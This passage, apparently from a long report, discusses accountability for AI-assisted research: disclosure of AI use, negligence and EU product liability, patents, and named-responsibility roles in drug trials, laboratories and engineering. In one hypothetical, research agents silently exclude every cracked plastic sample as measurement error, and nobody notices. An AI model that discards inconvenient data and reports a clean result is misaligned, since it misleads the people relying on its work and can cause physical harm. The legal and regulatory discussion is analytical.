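More than a third of the papers therefore disclosed mathematical use of AI, and De Bie thinks the true share is probably higher. But the count can't show how many authors hid their use of AI, because some of the 85 papers without a statement may not have involved any. De Bie emailed every paper's authors to ask for a statement or suggest improvements. By the time of writing, 33 had replied and several had promised to add a statement.

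Caparelli Piochi collects older studies, two of which compare AI use with disclosure. A 2024 study of 950,000 papers from 2023 and 2024 estimates that 9–16% involved AI, while fewer than 3% disclosed it. In a 2023 survey of 416 researchers, 37% had used AI for manuscripts and 14% had disclosed doing so. If both percentages refer to everyone surveyed, fewer than two in five users disclosed it.

The difference between these figures and De Bie's does not show that researchers have become more honest. The older studies mostly concern help with writing, from a time when models could do little original mathematics. De Bie looked at a single week in two fields, shortly after the Navier–Stokes announcement had drawn mathematicians' attention to AI. The older studies do suggest that, when disclosure was largely voluntary, many authors who used AI did not disclose it.

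### Why authors might hide it

Caparelli Piochi blames the rules about credit when authors don't disclose their use of AI. If journals refuse to credit AI and give authors no other way to recognize its work, an author who doesn't mention the AI can claim all the credit. She may also expect readers to think less of her if she discloses it, and the experiments in which people gave Robin less credit for using a language model suggest she would be right.

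An honest record can also be used against its author. If Dr. Novak wrote "None" in the data row, she would create evidence that she knew a step was unchecked and published anyway, which could help show recklessness under the US misconduct rule. That would be harder to prove if she wrote nothing. Universities could reduce the incentive to write nothing by treating a missing record as more serious than an admitted gap.

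Some authors don't think there is anything to report. Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, argue that the original reasons for requiring disclosure apply less and less to writing help. Their argument is fairly convincing for grammar and style, but it does not extend to an agent that chooses the hypothesis. Other authors admit to using AI but refuse to name the model, as some told De Bie, which makes their work hard to repeat.

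Authors who hide AI use are also unlikely to face serious consequences. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, describes reviewing 42 submissions for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. At least 12 were poor papers that relied heavily on AI. The conference required disclosure, but Kretschmer found the policy vague, and authors who broke it were rarely disciplined. One team admitted that it had never read its own submission, which was an experiment to test whether AI-generated papers could get past human referees.

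De Bie recommends that authors also state when they have not used AI. The publisher Springer has told at least one editorial board that it will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026. Once every paper must have a statement, an author who wants to hide an agent's work has to write a false one, which an editor can punish more easily than an omission.

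## How the law makes companies answer for AI-assisted work

A guarantor can correct a paper, but people injured because someone relied on it may also need money for medical bills and lost wages. They usually have to sue to get it, and the most promising defendant is normally a company.

Suppose an AI company's research agents conclude that a cheap new plastic keeps its strength at 150 °C, and the company publishes the result. A manufacturer reads the paper and uses the plastic for pressure cooker lids. Several lids crack, and escaping steam burns people nearby. The agents had excluded every sample that cracked early, treating those readings as measurement errors, and nobody at the company noticed.

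One of the injured people, a home cook, could try four routes to compensation:

| Route | What she must prove | Who would probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone owed her reasonable care, did not take it and so caused her injury | The manufacturer, and possibly the AI company |
| Vicarious liability | An employee wronged her in the course of their work | The employer |
| Product liability | The cooker was defective and the defect injured her | The manufacturer or importer |
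| Contract | Someone broke a promise they had made to her | The shop that sold her the cooker |

### Negligence

The California Senate Judiciary Committee notes in a bill analysis that the state generally holds people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill". For example, a cook injured by a pressurized container has a good case against the manufacturer if it made the container from a new material and sold it without testing it properly.

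The cook's case against the AI company is harder, because the company sold her nothing and may never have thought about cookers. American judges often consult the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute. Under one of its rules, a person who carelessly gives out false information can be liable when someone reasonably relies on it and physical harm follows. The rule also covers third parties the speaker should have expected to be put in danger. The cook's case would be stronger if the paper had recommended the plastic for kitchenware than if it had only reported a laboratory measurement. The company would argue that no sensible manufacturer relies on a single paper.

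She would also have to show what a careful company would have done. If a chemist could have found the excluded samples in an afternoon, the company was probably careless not to look. The company could answer that few laboratories check their agents' work so closely. That answer might succeed under the US research misconduct rule, since a finding of misconduct requires a departure from accepted practice, but it may not succeed in a negligence case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not having working radios, although most tugs at the time did not carry them.

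### California's AB 316

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts reports that some AI developers had tried this defense, and calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

The law helps the cook less than its supporters might hope. She still has to prove that somebody at the company was careless, because AB 316 removes a defense without making anyone automatically liable. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defendants may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". So the company's lawyers cannot blame the agents' autonomy, but they can argue that no reasonable chemist would have expected the agents to throw out the failed samples. These arguments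 are similar, and courts will have to decide how much of the banned one lawyers can still use when they argue about foreseeability.

The company can also blame the manufacturer for not testing the lids, but it presumably can't assign a share of the fault to the agents, since an AI system is not a legal person.

### Why an AI agent is not an employee

If a junior chemist at the AI company had carelessly thrown out the samples, the cook would not need to show that the managers did anything wrong. Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it hired and supervised them carefully.

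An AI agent may do the same job as a chemist, but it can't sign an employment contract. More importantly, vicarious liability makes an employer liable for a wrong that an employee commits, and only a legal person can commit a wrong. An AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense either. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

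A company that replaces its chemists with agents could therefore become harder to sue. The cook needs to prove only that the chemist was careless if a chemist made the mistake, but if an agent made it, she has to find a careless human decision, such as publishing without a review or giving one person hundreds of papers to approve. The company would be vicariously liable if a supervisor carelessly ignored a warning about the missing samples, though perhaps nobody saw one.

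Legislators could close this gap by going further than AB 316 and making a company liable whenever its agent does something that would be negligent if an employee did it. Courts would then compare the agent's conduct with a careful chemist's, a standard they already know how to apply.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

Under product liability, the cook does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Most US states apply some version of it to manufacturers. In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires her to prove that the lid was defective and that the defect injured her. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and a lid that cracks in ordinary use clearly does. The manufacturer could avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific knowledge of the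 time could not have revealed the defect, but heating a few lids in a laboratory would have revealed this one. If the manufacturer is based outside the EU, she can claim from the importer.

The directive replaces rules from 1985 and covers products marketed after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to pass their own laws. According to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, Germany published its law on October 27, but Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by December 4. An EU directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another, so an Austrian cook might have to rely on the older law for a while.

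The main change for AI is that software now counts as a product, whether people install it or use it online, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. The European Parliament and Council also say that a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior remains liable for harm caused by that behavior. This is stronger than AB 316, because a claimant doesn't have to show that someone's carelessness led to the behavior.

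The directive also makes defects in complex products easier to prove. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. If technical complexity still makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely, and the defendant then has to disprove it. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

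### Whether a research finding is a product

The AI company in the example published a paper and did not sell the cooker or the plastic. The directive's preamble excludes information, including the contents of e-books and "the mere source code of software".

The EU's Court of Justice had already reached a similar result under the 1985 rules. In 2021 it considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for joint pain. The column told readers to leave the horseradish on for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The plastic and kidney papers look much like that column. A patient whose doctor relied on the kidney study would have to prove negligence instead.

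American courts have drawn a similar line. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in the book were not a product. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court said charts were different because they are technical tools, more like a compass. By that reasoning, a table of material strengths that feeds directly into design software might be a product even if a paper containing the same numbers isn't.

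In Europe, liability can also depend on format. If the AI company supplied a file that a 3D printer could use to make the lid, the file would count as a product, even if the company gave it away as part of its business. The file and the paper could contain the same mistake, but the cook could sue without proving fault only over the file.

The outcome would be less clear if the manufacturer had rented the agents and used them to find a heat-resistant plastic. The agents are software, so the cook could argue that a defective product caused her injury. Their developer would reply that the software only produced information, which the manufacturer chose to use. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects that courts will have to decide when software errors justify compensation.

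The developer's reply that its software produces only information seems too broad. Software that reads medical scans also produces only information, and a patient could die because it missed a tumor. If courts always accepted the reply, the directive would not cover many of the AI systems it was meant to include. The cook's position is weaker than the patient's, though, because the manufacturer could have tested the plastic before anyone used it.

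If the finding is only information, a European cook who wants to sue the AI company has to prove fault under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament split in October over whether new liability rules were needed. Socialists and Greens wanted them, while the center-right thought the EU's AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act to also cover AI testing and development. This would matter for research because an agent can hurt someone during an experiment, before any company has a product to sell.

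### Contracts and terms of use

The cook has no contract with the AI company, and neither does the manufacturer if it only read the paper. The manufacturer also has losses to recover, such as the cost of recalling the lids, but the EU directive doesn't cover them because it compensates only natural persons and excludes purely financial losses.

If the manufacturer had rented the agents, the outcome of a dispute with their developer would depend largon the developer's terms. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 gave users ownership of the output as far as the law allowed, and required them to evaluate its accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. The terms also limited OpenAI's liability to $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. If an engineer at the manufacturer had chosen the plastic with a $200-a-month subscription,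 the limit would have been at most $2,400, a small part of the cost of a recall. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 also let customers own the output and made them responsible for evaluating it.

These terms resemble the journals' rules in that whoever benefits from the work must also check it. A customer who doesn't know how the agents selected their data may be unable to check the work, but is still responsible for it under the terms. Companies other than AI model developers also shift risk to their customers. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses that an AI agent causes.

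A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so the developer can't use its terms against the cook. The directive also bars businesses from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person. Terms of use are therefore most effective against the customer, which may have to compensate everyone else but recover almost nothing itself.

### How patents divide the roles

Suppose the plastic had worked and the AI company wanted a patent. The patent would credit a human inventor, but the company could own it and collect the profits, because employees usually transfer their rights to their employer. The people who prepare the application, including the inventor and the patent attorney, must be candid with the patent office and disclose anything they know that could affect whether it should grant the patent. If they deliberately hide such information, a court can rule the whole patent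 unenforceable.

Under US patent law, an AI cannot be an inventor. Stephen Thaler filed two US patent applications naming only his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, ruled that an inventor must be a natural person. The court did not decide how much help from AI a human inventor may have.

The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) replaced guidance from February 2024. The earlier version had adapted a test for deciding which of several people are joint inventors. The USPTO now considers that test irrelevant when one person works with an AI system, because the system isn't a person and so can't be a joint inventor. The office compares AI to laboratory equipment and asks only whether the human conceived the invention. Conception requires "a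 specific, settled idea, a particular solution to the problem at hand", and a general goal or research plan is not enough. The patent lawyers Rich and Borella (2025) regard the revision as a change of emphasis, because both versions rely on the same court decisions.

Under this test, a chemist who asked the agents for a plastic that could withstand 150 °C had only a goal. If the agents supplied the formula, nobody conceived the invention in the legal sense, and the company should not get a patent. But the patent office generally presumes that the people named on an application are the real inventors. The company therefore has a reason to exaggerate the chemist's contribution, just as researchers have a reason to exaggerate their own when a journal requires a human author.

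Exaggerating the human role in an invention is risky because the US patent office's guidance does not bind courts. The law firm Nixon Peabody warns that a patent may be invalid if the records show that AI conceived the invention, according to 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026). The firm thinks a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate all of a patent's claims. It advises companies to record each inventor's contribution in detail and to consider keeping an invention secret if no human clearly conceived it.

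Those records could also help the cook. A company that told the patent office its chemist had conceived the plastic would find it awkward to tell a jury that none of its staff understood the agents' work. The patent itself wouldn't help the cook, because the office does not certify that an invention is safe.

The duty of candor also applies to what people learn from AI. Akopyan (2026), in *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS*, explains that a conversation with an AI system can create a duty to disclose if it shows them relevant information. Asking another AI to check the work is a poor substitute for reading it. Kline (2026), in *In re Mitchell*, describes a patent attorney who used one AI tool to draft arguments about a patent's meaning and another to review them, but incorrect citations still reached the court.

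### When individuals answer

The cook could sue the employee who approved the paper if he was careless, but she would normally prefer to sue the company because it has more money. Executives rarely have to pay for a mistake they took no part in. The best-known exception is the responsible corporate officer doctrine.

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a US food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 stores. Inspectors found rodents in one of its warehouses in 1971 and again in 1972. Park said that he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction under federal food law. The government had to prove only that his position gave him the authority to prevent or promptly correct the problem and that he had failed to do so, not that he knew about the rodents on the day of the violation or had helped cause them.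 He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation.

The doctrine handles one problem with automated research well, because an executive can't escape liability by choosing not to find out what the agents are doing. It also holds people accountable for what they can stop, so it should not turn a powerless employee into a moral crumple zone. But it does not limit how much one person can be responsible for. Park was fined only $250, though some later defendants have gone to prison. Prosecutors use the doctrine mainly for food, drugs and medical devices, so it might apply to the head of a company that made a heart valve from the faulty plastic, but probably not to the head of the AI company.

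Executives also answer personally for their companies' accounts. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report and that, as far as they know, it contains no important false statement. They must also certify that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the violation is willful.

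A chief executive isn't expected to check every invoice before certifying the report, just as the ATLAS spokesperson relies on reviews by many other physicists before giving the final signature. Unlike Park, an executive who honestly believed the report was accurate would not be guilty of this crime, but having to evaluate the controls makes it harder for executives to keep themselves ignorant of problems. No comparable US law requires executives to certify research findings. In the EU, however, developers who sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI must allocate responsibilities for severe risks within the company, as DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains.

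### What the courts leave out

The cook can sue because she was burned. Most research errors don't injure anyone, and courts usually award damages only for kinds of harm that the law recognizes. If another laboratory loses two years and money trying to improve the plastic, it will generally struggle to recover its losses from strangers whose paper it chose to trust.

A company that publishes a false theorem would usually not owe damages. OpenAI accepted responsibility for the correctness of its proofs, but that probably gave nobody a right to compensation if one is wrong. A missing citation is even less likely to lead to damages. Copyright protects the wording of a paper but not its ideas, so Stephen Miller would have little to sue over if OpenAI's model reused his method in different words. However, if a company that sells shares misleads investors about an important result, those who lose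 money may be able to sue.

Even when someone is injured, a company can treat damages as a cost of business. Suppose checking the excluded samples would cost $50,000 and remove a 1% chance of injuries causing $10 million in harm. The check is worth doing because it prevents $100,000 of expected harm. But if injured people can prove their case for only 30% of that harm, the company expects to pay $30,000 in damages, so it saves $20,000 by skipping the check.

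US courts can sometimes add punitive damages, which would make skipping the check more expensive, but they generally do so only for conduct much worse than carelessness. Bad publicity might also make the check worthwhile. Neither necessarily affects the manager who decided to skip the check, since the company pays the damages and the manager may have changed jobs by the time the first lid cracks.

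## Responsible persons in medical research and manufacture

The rules on medicines and medical tests make one named person responsible, before the work starts, for what many other people do. Elsewhere, the victim of an injury usually has to work out afterwards who was careless. A study director runs a laboratory safety study, usually on animals, and a principal investigator runs a drug trial at a hospital or clinic. In the European Union, a Qualified Person certifies each batch of a medicine before the maker can sell it. In the United States, a laboratory director is responsible for the tests that a medical laboratory runs on patients' samples.

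| Role | What they must know | What they can stop | Limit on workload | What they can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study director | The protocol, the raw data and anything that went wrong | The study, or a report they refuse to sign | No number | Their post |
| Principal investigator | The protocol and the drug's known risks | The trial at their own site | No number | The right to test experimental products |
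| Qualified Person | How the maker produced and tested the batch | The sale of the batch | No number | The right to certify medicines |
| Laboratory director | Whether staff, methods and equipment give reliable results | Results from a faulty test | Five laboratories | The right to run a laboratory |

### The study director and the quality assurance unit

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its rules for safety studies in 1978, after investigators found fraud at a large contract firm, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories. The firm's staff had invented results and replaced dead animals with live ones without recording the replacements.

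One of those rules, 21 CFR 58.33, makes the study director "the single point of study control". According to the text on FindLaw, she has overall responsibility for the technical conduct of the study and for interpreting, analyzing, documenting and reporting its results. A pathologist may examine the tissue and a statistician may analyze the data, but the director signs the final report. If the drug company later publishes the study under its own scientists' names, she is still the person an FDA inspector will ask about it. The Environmental Protection Agency has an almost identically worded rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

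The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sec. 58.31 Testing facility management* requires the laboratory's managers to appoint the director before the study begins, replace her promptly if necessary, and make sure there is a quality assurance unit. Nobody in this unit may help direct or conduct the study it monitors. The unit inspects the work in progress, reports problems to the director and to management, and compares the final report with the raw data. It then signs a statement giving the dates of its inspections.

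Dr. Novak, the researcher in the kidney study, had no such unit. She was the only person who checked the agent's code, and she wanted to publish the result. An independent auditor with access to the hospital records would have had a better chance of finding the duplicates, but might still have missed them. Such a unit mainly checks whether the staff followed the protocol and reported what they found. If the protocol had contained the faulty matching rule, an auditor could have confirmed that the agent followed it and still missed the duplicates.

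The FDA does not limit how many studies one person may direct, but the quality assurance unit keeps a master schedule that lists each study with its director, so managers and inspectors can see how many each director has. Penalties for breaking the rules fall mostly on the laboratory, which the FDA can disqualify. The director's main risk is that her employer will replace her.

### The principal investigator

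An investigator in a US drug trial signs Form FDA 1572. She promises to follow the protocol, conduct or supervise the trial personally, report harmful effects to the sponsor (usually the drug company), keep accurate records and make sure everyone assisting her understands these duties. Knowingly making a false statement on the form is a crime. FDA's *Federal Regulations for Clinical Investigators* also lists a rule requiring sponsors to disclose investigators' financial interests that could affect the reliability of the data.

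An investigator in a large trial may be one of two hundred and be credited only with a line in an appendix, but she is still fully answerable for her own site. Hospitals sometimes call two doctors "co-principal investigators", but *The Clinical Research Investigator* (2022), from the trial professionals' association ACRP, notes that the regulations do not define the term.

The investigator can delegate most of the work to other people or firms, but she remains ultimately responsible for it under ICH E6(R3), the international guideline on running trials, which took its current form in January 2025. She must keep a record of who does the important tasks, and should supervise most closely where a mistake could hurt participants or make the data unreliable. The FDA likewise tells investigators in training slides to focus on critical data and high-risk areas. In the kidney study, that would have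 meant focusing on the step that matched records to patients, because every later number depended on it.

Sponsors delegate too, often to a contract research firm that recruits the sites and monitors the data. US law lets a sponsor transfer its legal obligations to the firm in writing, and any obligation not described in the document stays with the sponsor. If the firm fails to meet an obligation it has taken on, it faces the same regulatory action a sponsor would. Under ICH E6(R3), by contrast, the sponsor can transfer activities but keeps ultimate responsibility for them. Someone who both starts and conducts a trial has the duties of both sponsor and investigator, according to another set of FDA slides.

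The FDA can disqualify an investigator who repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules or submits false information. A single careless mistake would not normally be enough. The investigator gets a chance to explain herself and can ask for a hearing. If she is disqualified, she may no longer receive experimental drugs or devices, and the FDA re-examines applications that rely on her data. This gives sponsors a reason to watch their investigators, since problems at one site can delay an approval worth billions.

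No federal rule caps the number of trials one investigator may run. FDA guidance from 2009 only mentions that running several studies at once can make supervision inadequate.

### What the Gelsinger case cost

Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of a rare liver disorder, joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in September 1999. Doctors infused him with a modified virus carrying a working copy of the gene he needed, and he died four days later.

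James Wilson, who led the university's gene therapy institute, was the trial's sponsor and had founded a company with a stake in the technique. He did not treat the patients. The surgeon Steven Raper gave the infusion, and Mark Batshaw was another lead researcher.

The US Justice Department alleged that earlier participants had suffered toxic reactions that should have ended the trial before Gelsinger was treated. It also alleged that the researchers had misrepresented these results in reports to regulators and ethics reviewers, and had not told participants about all the expected dangers. The FDA began proceedings to disqualify Wilson in 2000.

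In a 2005 settlement, the university paid $517,496 and Wilson accepted a five-year bar on leading FDA-regulated trials. Raper and Batshaw accepted lighter restrictions. None of them admitted wrongdoing. Wilson remained a professor, and his laboratory went on to discover viruses used in later gene therapies.

A sponsor receives the safety reports and can halt the trial, so Wilson had more power to prevent the death than most of the people who treated Gelsinger. He was therefore not a moral crumple zone, even though other people were at the bedside. The settlement took away the specific power he had allegedly misused, which a fine would not have done. Its weakness was that it came more than five years after the death.

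### The Qualified Person

A company that makes medicines in the European Union must always have at least one Qualified Person available. Directive 2001/83/EC requires this person to have a degree in pharmacy, chemistry, medicine or a related science, as well as practical experience. The company can't sell a batch until the Qualified Person certifies in a register that the company made and checked it according to the law and the medicine's marketing authorization.

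EU guidance lets the qualified person rely on records and colleagues' written confirmations instead of running the tests herself, provided that the company's quality system works and she understands the product and how the company makes it. Member states can suspend her while they investigate a complaint. The guidance does not limit how many batches she can certify.

Few people outside the factory will learn the Qualified Person's name, though the scientists who discovered the medicine may win prizes for it. Her obscurity causes little trouble because, like a company's auditor, she can refuse to approve the work. Patients also don't need to know who she is, as long as the regulator does.

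### The laboratory director and the cap

eCFR's *§ 493.1445 Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities* lists the duties of someone who directs a US laboratory that runs complex tests on patients' samples. She must make sure that the methods are accurate enough for patient care, that staff show they can perform a test reliably before they use it on patients' samples, and that the laboratory reports results only when the test is working properly. She must also specify in writing who may perform each test and whether anyone has to review a result before it goes out. She can delegate many of these duties but remains responsible for them.

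The same rule allows each individual to direct "no more than five laboratories". The other three roles have no numerical limit on how much one person can answer for. COLA, which accredits laboratories, reports in *Do You Meet CLIA Requirements?* that it occasionally has to turn down an application because the named director already has five. Some states set stricter limits. The cap excludes laboratories that run only the simplest tests, and under the Illinois Department of Public Health's *Number of Laboratories Permitted to Operate*, a director with five laboratories can serve others in a lesser role, such as technical supervisor.

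An official can enforce this cap by counting laboratories, without judging whether a director is overworked. But five small clinics might run a few hundred tests a day between them, while five hospital laboratories might run tens of thousands.

A director can also neglect a single laboratory. Sunil Dhawan, a dermatologist, became laboratory director at the blood-testing company Theranos in late 2014. He testified at the 2021 trial of its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, that he had spent only a few hours on the job over several months. The rules at the time let a director be available by phone or email. Regulators have since required directors to visit at least once every six months and to document the visits. This makes total absence harder, but two short visits a year would meet the minimum.

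Inspectors can treat a failure to direct a laboratory properly as a separate violation. In January 2024 they found a Memphis laboratory out of compliance with the conditions for its director, technical supervisor and testing staff, according to the *Summary Statement of Deficiencies* (2024). They also cited its virology testing and its enrollment in proficiency testing, in which an outside program sends a laboratory samples to analyze and checks its results. If regulators revoke a laboratory's certificate, the law generally bars its owner and operator from running another for two years, and the director can count as an operator.

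### AI in drug manufacturing and applications

European regulators are now deciding what these roles should involve when a model does part of the work. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft on AI in drug manufacturing from an international group of medicines inspectorates, would bar generative AI, including large language models, from critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Any model used there would have to give the same output for the same input and not keep learning during use. In less critical work, qualified staff would have to make sure that a language model's output was suitable.

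If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a human makes the final decision, the draft requires it to document that person's responsibility, keep records and monitor how consistently she performs, as it would for any other manual task. For critical processes, she may have to check every output. Journals require far less of authors who review an agent's work, since nobody measures how well they do it.

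Even good reviewers can miss an error that shows only across many outputs. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug company that used AI to rate the risk of manufacturing problems. Each rating looked plausible, and the quality team approved it. When Bhandari and the company compared several months of ratings, they saw that one site never received a "high". The model's training data came from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a problem was described without words from that data, such as "sterile", the model rated it low or medium, even in some cases where the rating should have been high.

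The final annex may not keep the ban on generative AI. Regulators consulted on the draft from July to October 2025, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) counted about 1,300 comments. Industry groups asked EMA to allow language models in critical uses with suitable safeguards. In *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA announced a workshop on June 30, 2026, where one question for experts was whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for AI under any combination of guardrails and oversight. In *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026), EMA promised the European Commission a final text by the end of 2026, but the annex was still a draft when Bhandari wrote on November 4.

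Mondaq's *EU consults on new GMP rules for AI in pharma manufacturing* notes that companies remain fully responsible for data that AI produces or influences, even when an outside vendor hosts the system.

The FDA has taken a broader but less prescriptive approach. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under the draft, a company should state what question the model is used to answer, how much the decision depends on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be, then collect evidence in proportion to the risk. Minutes of a June meeting from EMA (2026) still refer to FDA guidance as a draft. The two agencies also published ten joint principles in January 2026, according to the engineering society ISPE.

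Hogan Lovells' *FDA unveils long-awaited guidance on AI use* points out that the FDA draft does not cover drug discovery. An AI agent can therefore propose a useless compound without anyone having to vouch for its reasoning. That is sensible, because the compound still has to pass checks by a study director, several investigators and the FDA before patients can buy it. The kidney paper faced no comparable checks, because the drug was already on sale and doctors could change their prescriptions as soon as they read the paper.

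### What mock jurors do when a doctor and an AI disagree

Someone who is answerable for a decision will care how others judge her for overruling an AI system. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues with more than 1,300 members of the public. The participants acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. Bernstein's team varied what they learned about an AI system that had examined the same scan. These are the results for the brain bleed:

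| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time, but participants were more forgiving once they knew that the AI also made errors. They apparently treated the AI as a second expert.

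In a later experiment with 282 participants, the AI always flagged the scan and the radiologist always overruled it. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care if he read the scan only after seeing the AI's result. This fell to 53% if he had also read it beforehand. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that reading every scan twice takes longer but should reduce liability. His co-author Grayson Baird warned that radiologists may stop disagreeing with AI because doing so is too risky, and that patients would then have unnecessary scans and worry.

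In Germany, judges rather than juries decide malpractice cases, and they rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) therefore tested 248 German doctors as well as 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Each participant read about a patient with ovarian cancer who was harmed after a doctor chose either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. They then rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same choice.

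| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The article prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip.)

Americans rated the doctor's choice 0.42 points higher if the AI agreed with it, whichever dose the doctor chose. Choosing the standard dose raised the rating by only 0.29 points. The German doctors rated an unusual dose as highly as the standard one if the AI had recommended it. German adults cared less about the AI and more about standard practice. The new American results match those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which used the same scenario with 2,000 American adults.

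Real trials might turn out differently, because these participants read short stories in which the patient always came to harm, and they did not deliberate with other jurors. Still, the results suggest that people would probably blame Dr. Novak more if she had dismissed an AI reviewer's warning about duplicate patients than if no AI had checked. That is a good reason to take warnings seriously, but also a reason not to run the reviewer at all. A journal could remove the incentive to skip the review by running the same check on every submission.

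### What automated research could borrow

Universities could copy some of these arrangements now, without a new law. Before an agent starts work, they could name one person who controls the study and ask a colleague from outside the project to compare the finished paper with the raw data. They could also keep a list of how many agent-run studies each person directs.

Other parts depend on a written protocol. A Qualified Person can check a batch of tablets against a specification, and a quality assurance unit can check the staff's work against their plan. An agent that chooses its own question has no such plan to be checked against. A researcher could let it explore half of the data, have it write a protocol, and then test its idea on the other half. This would expose many chance findings, though the kidney error could occur in both halves.

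Inspections are harder to copy. Drug companies let the FDA into their laboratories because they can't sell a drug in the United States without its approval. A journal has no such power over an AI company that can publish on its own website, as OpenAI did with its ten results. Mathematicians and economists also don't have a license that a regulator could take away, as engineers do. That license is one reason the engineers' rule of responsible charge, or direct control over the work they approve, has some force.

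A cap on workload needs someone to enforce it and a sensible unit to count. A limit of five papers a year would be easy to evade, because an agent could combine ten results in one paper. A limit on results would start arguments about what counts as a single result. Universities could instead require a minimum number of checking hours for each study, though they would first need to know how much a person can check in an hour. Even a crude limit might have helped the professor whose agents produce a paper every day, who is the research equivalent of the laboratory director. She could have used it to refuse the sixth project without admitting she was too busy to read it.

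## Responsible charge in engineering

In the United States, someone who offers engineering services to the public needs a license from a state board. Applicants usually need an engineering degree, about four years of experience and passing grades in two exams. The board can later take the license away for bad work, even if the work harmed no one.

A licensed engineer also has a seal, which used to be a hand-held stamp and is now often a digital image. She puts it on her finished drawings and reports next to her signature. City building departments generally won't approve structural plans for a hotel or a school without a seal, so she can hold up a project by refusing to seal the plans.

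### What the seal means

The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) writes model laws for its 69 member licensing boards. According to a definition in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026), a seal represents that the engineer "is in responsible control of the sealed document".

The more common term is responsible charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a membership organization, defines it as "being actively engaged in the engineering process, from conception to completion". NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, which quotes this definition, adds that the engineer must make the engineering decisions herself or supervise and control the people who do. Reviewing documents after someone else prepared them is not enough if she took no part in the design. By contrast, the Qualified Person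 at a medicine factory may certify a batch she did not help make.

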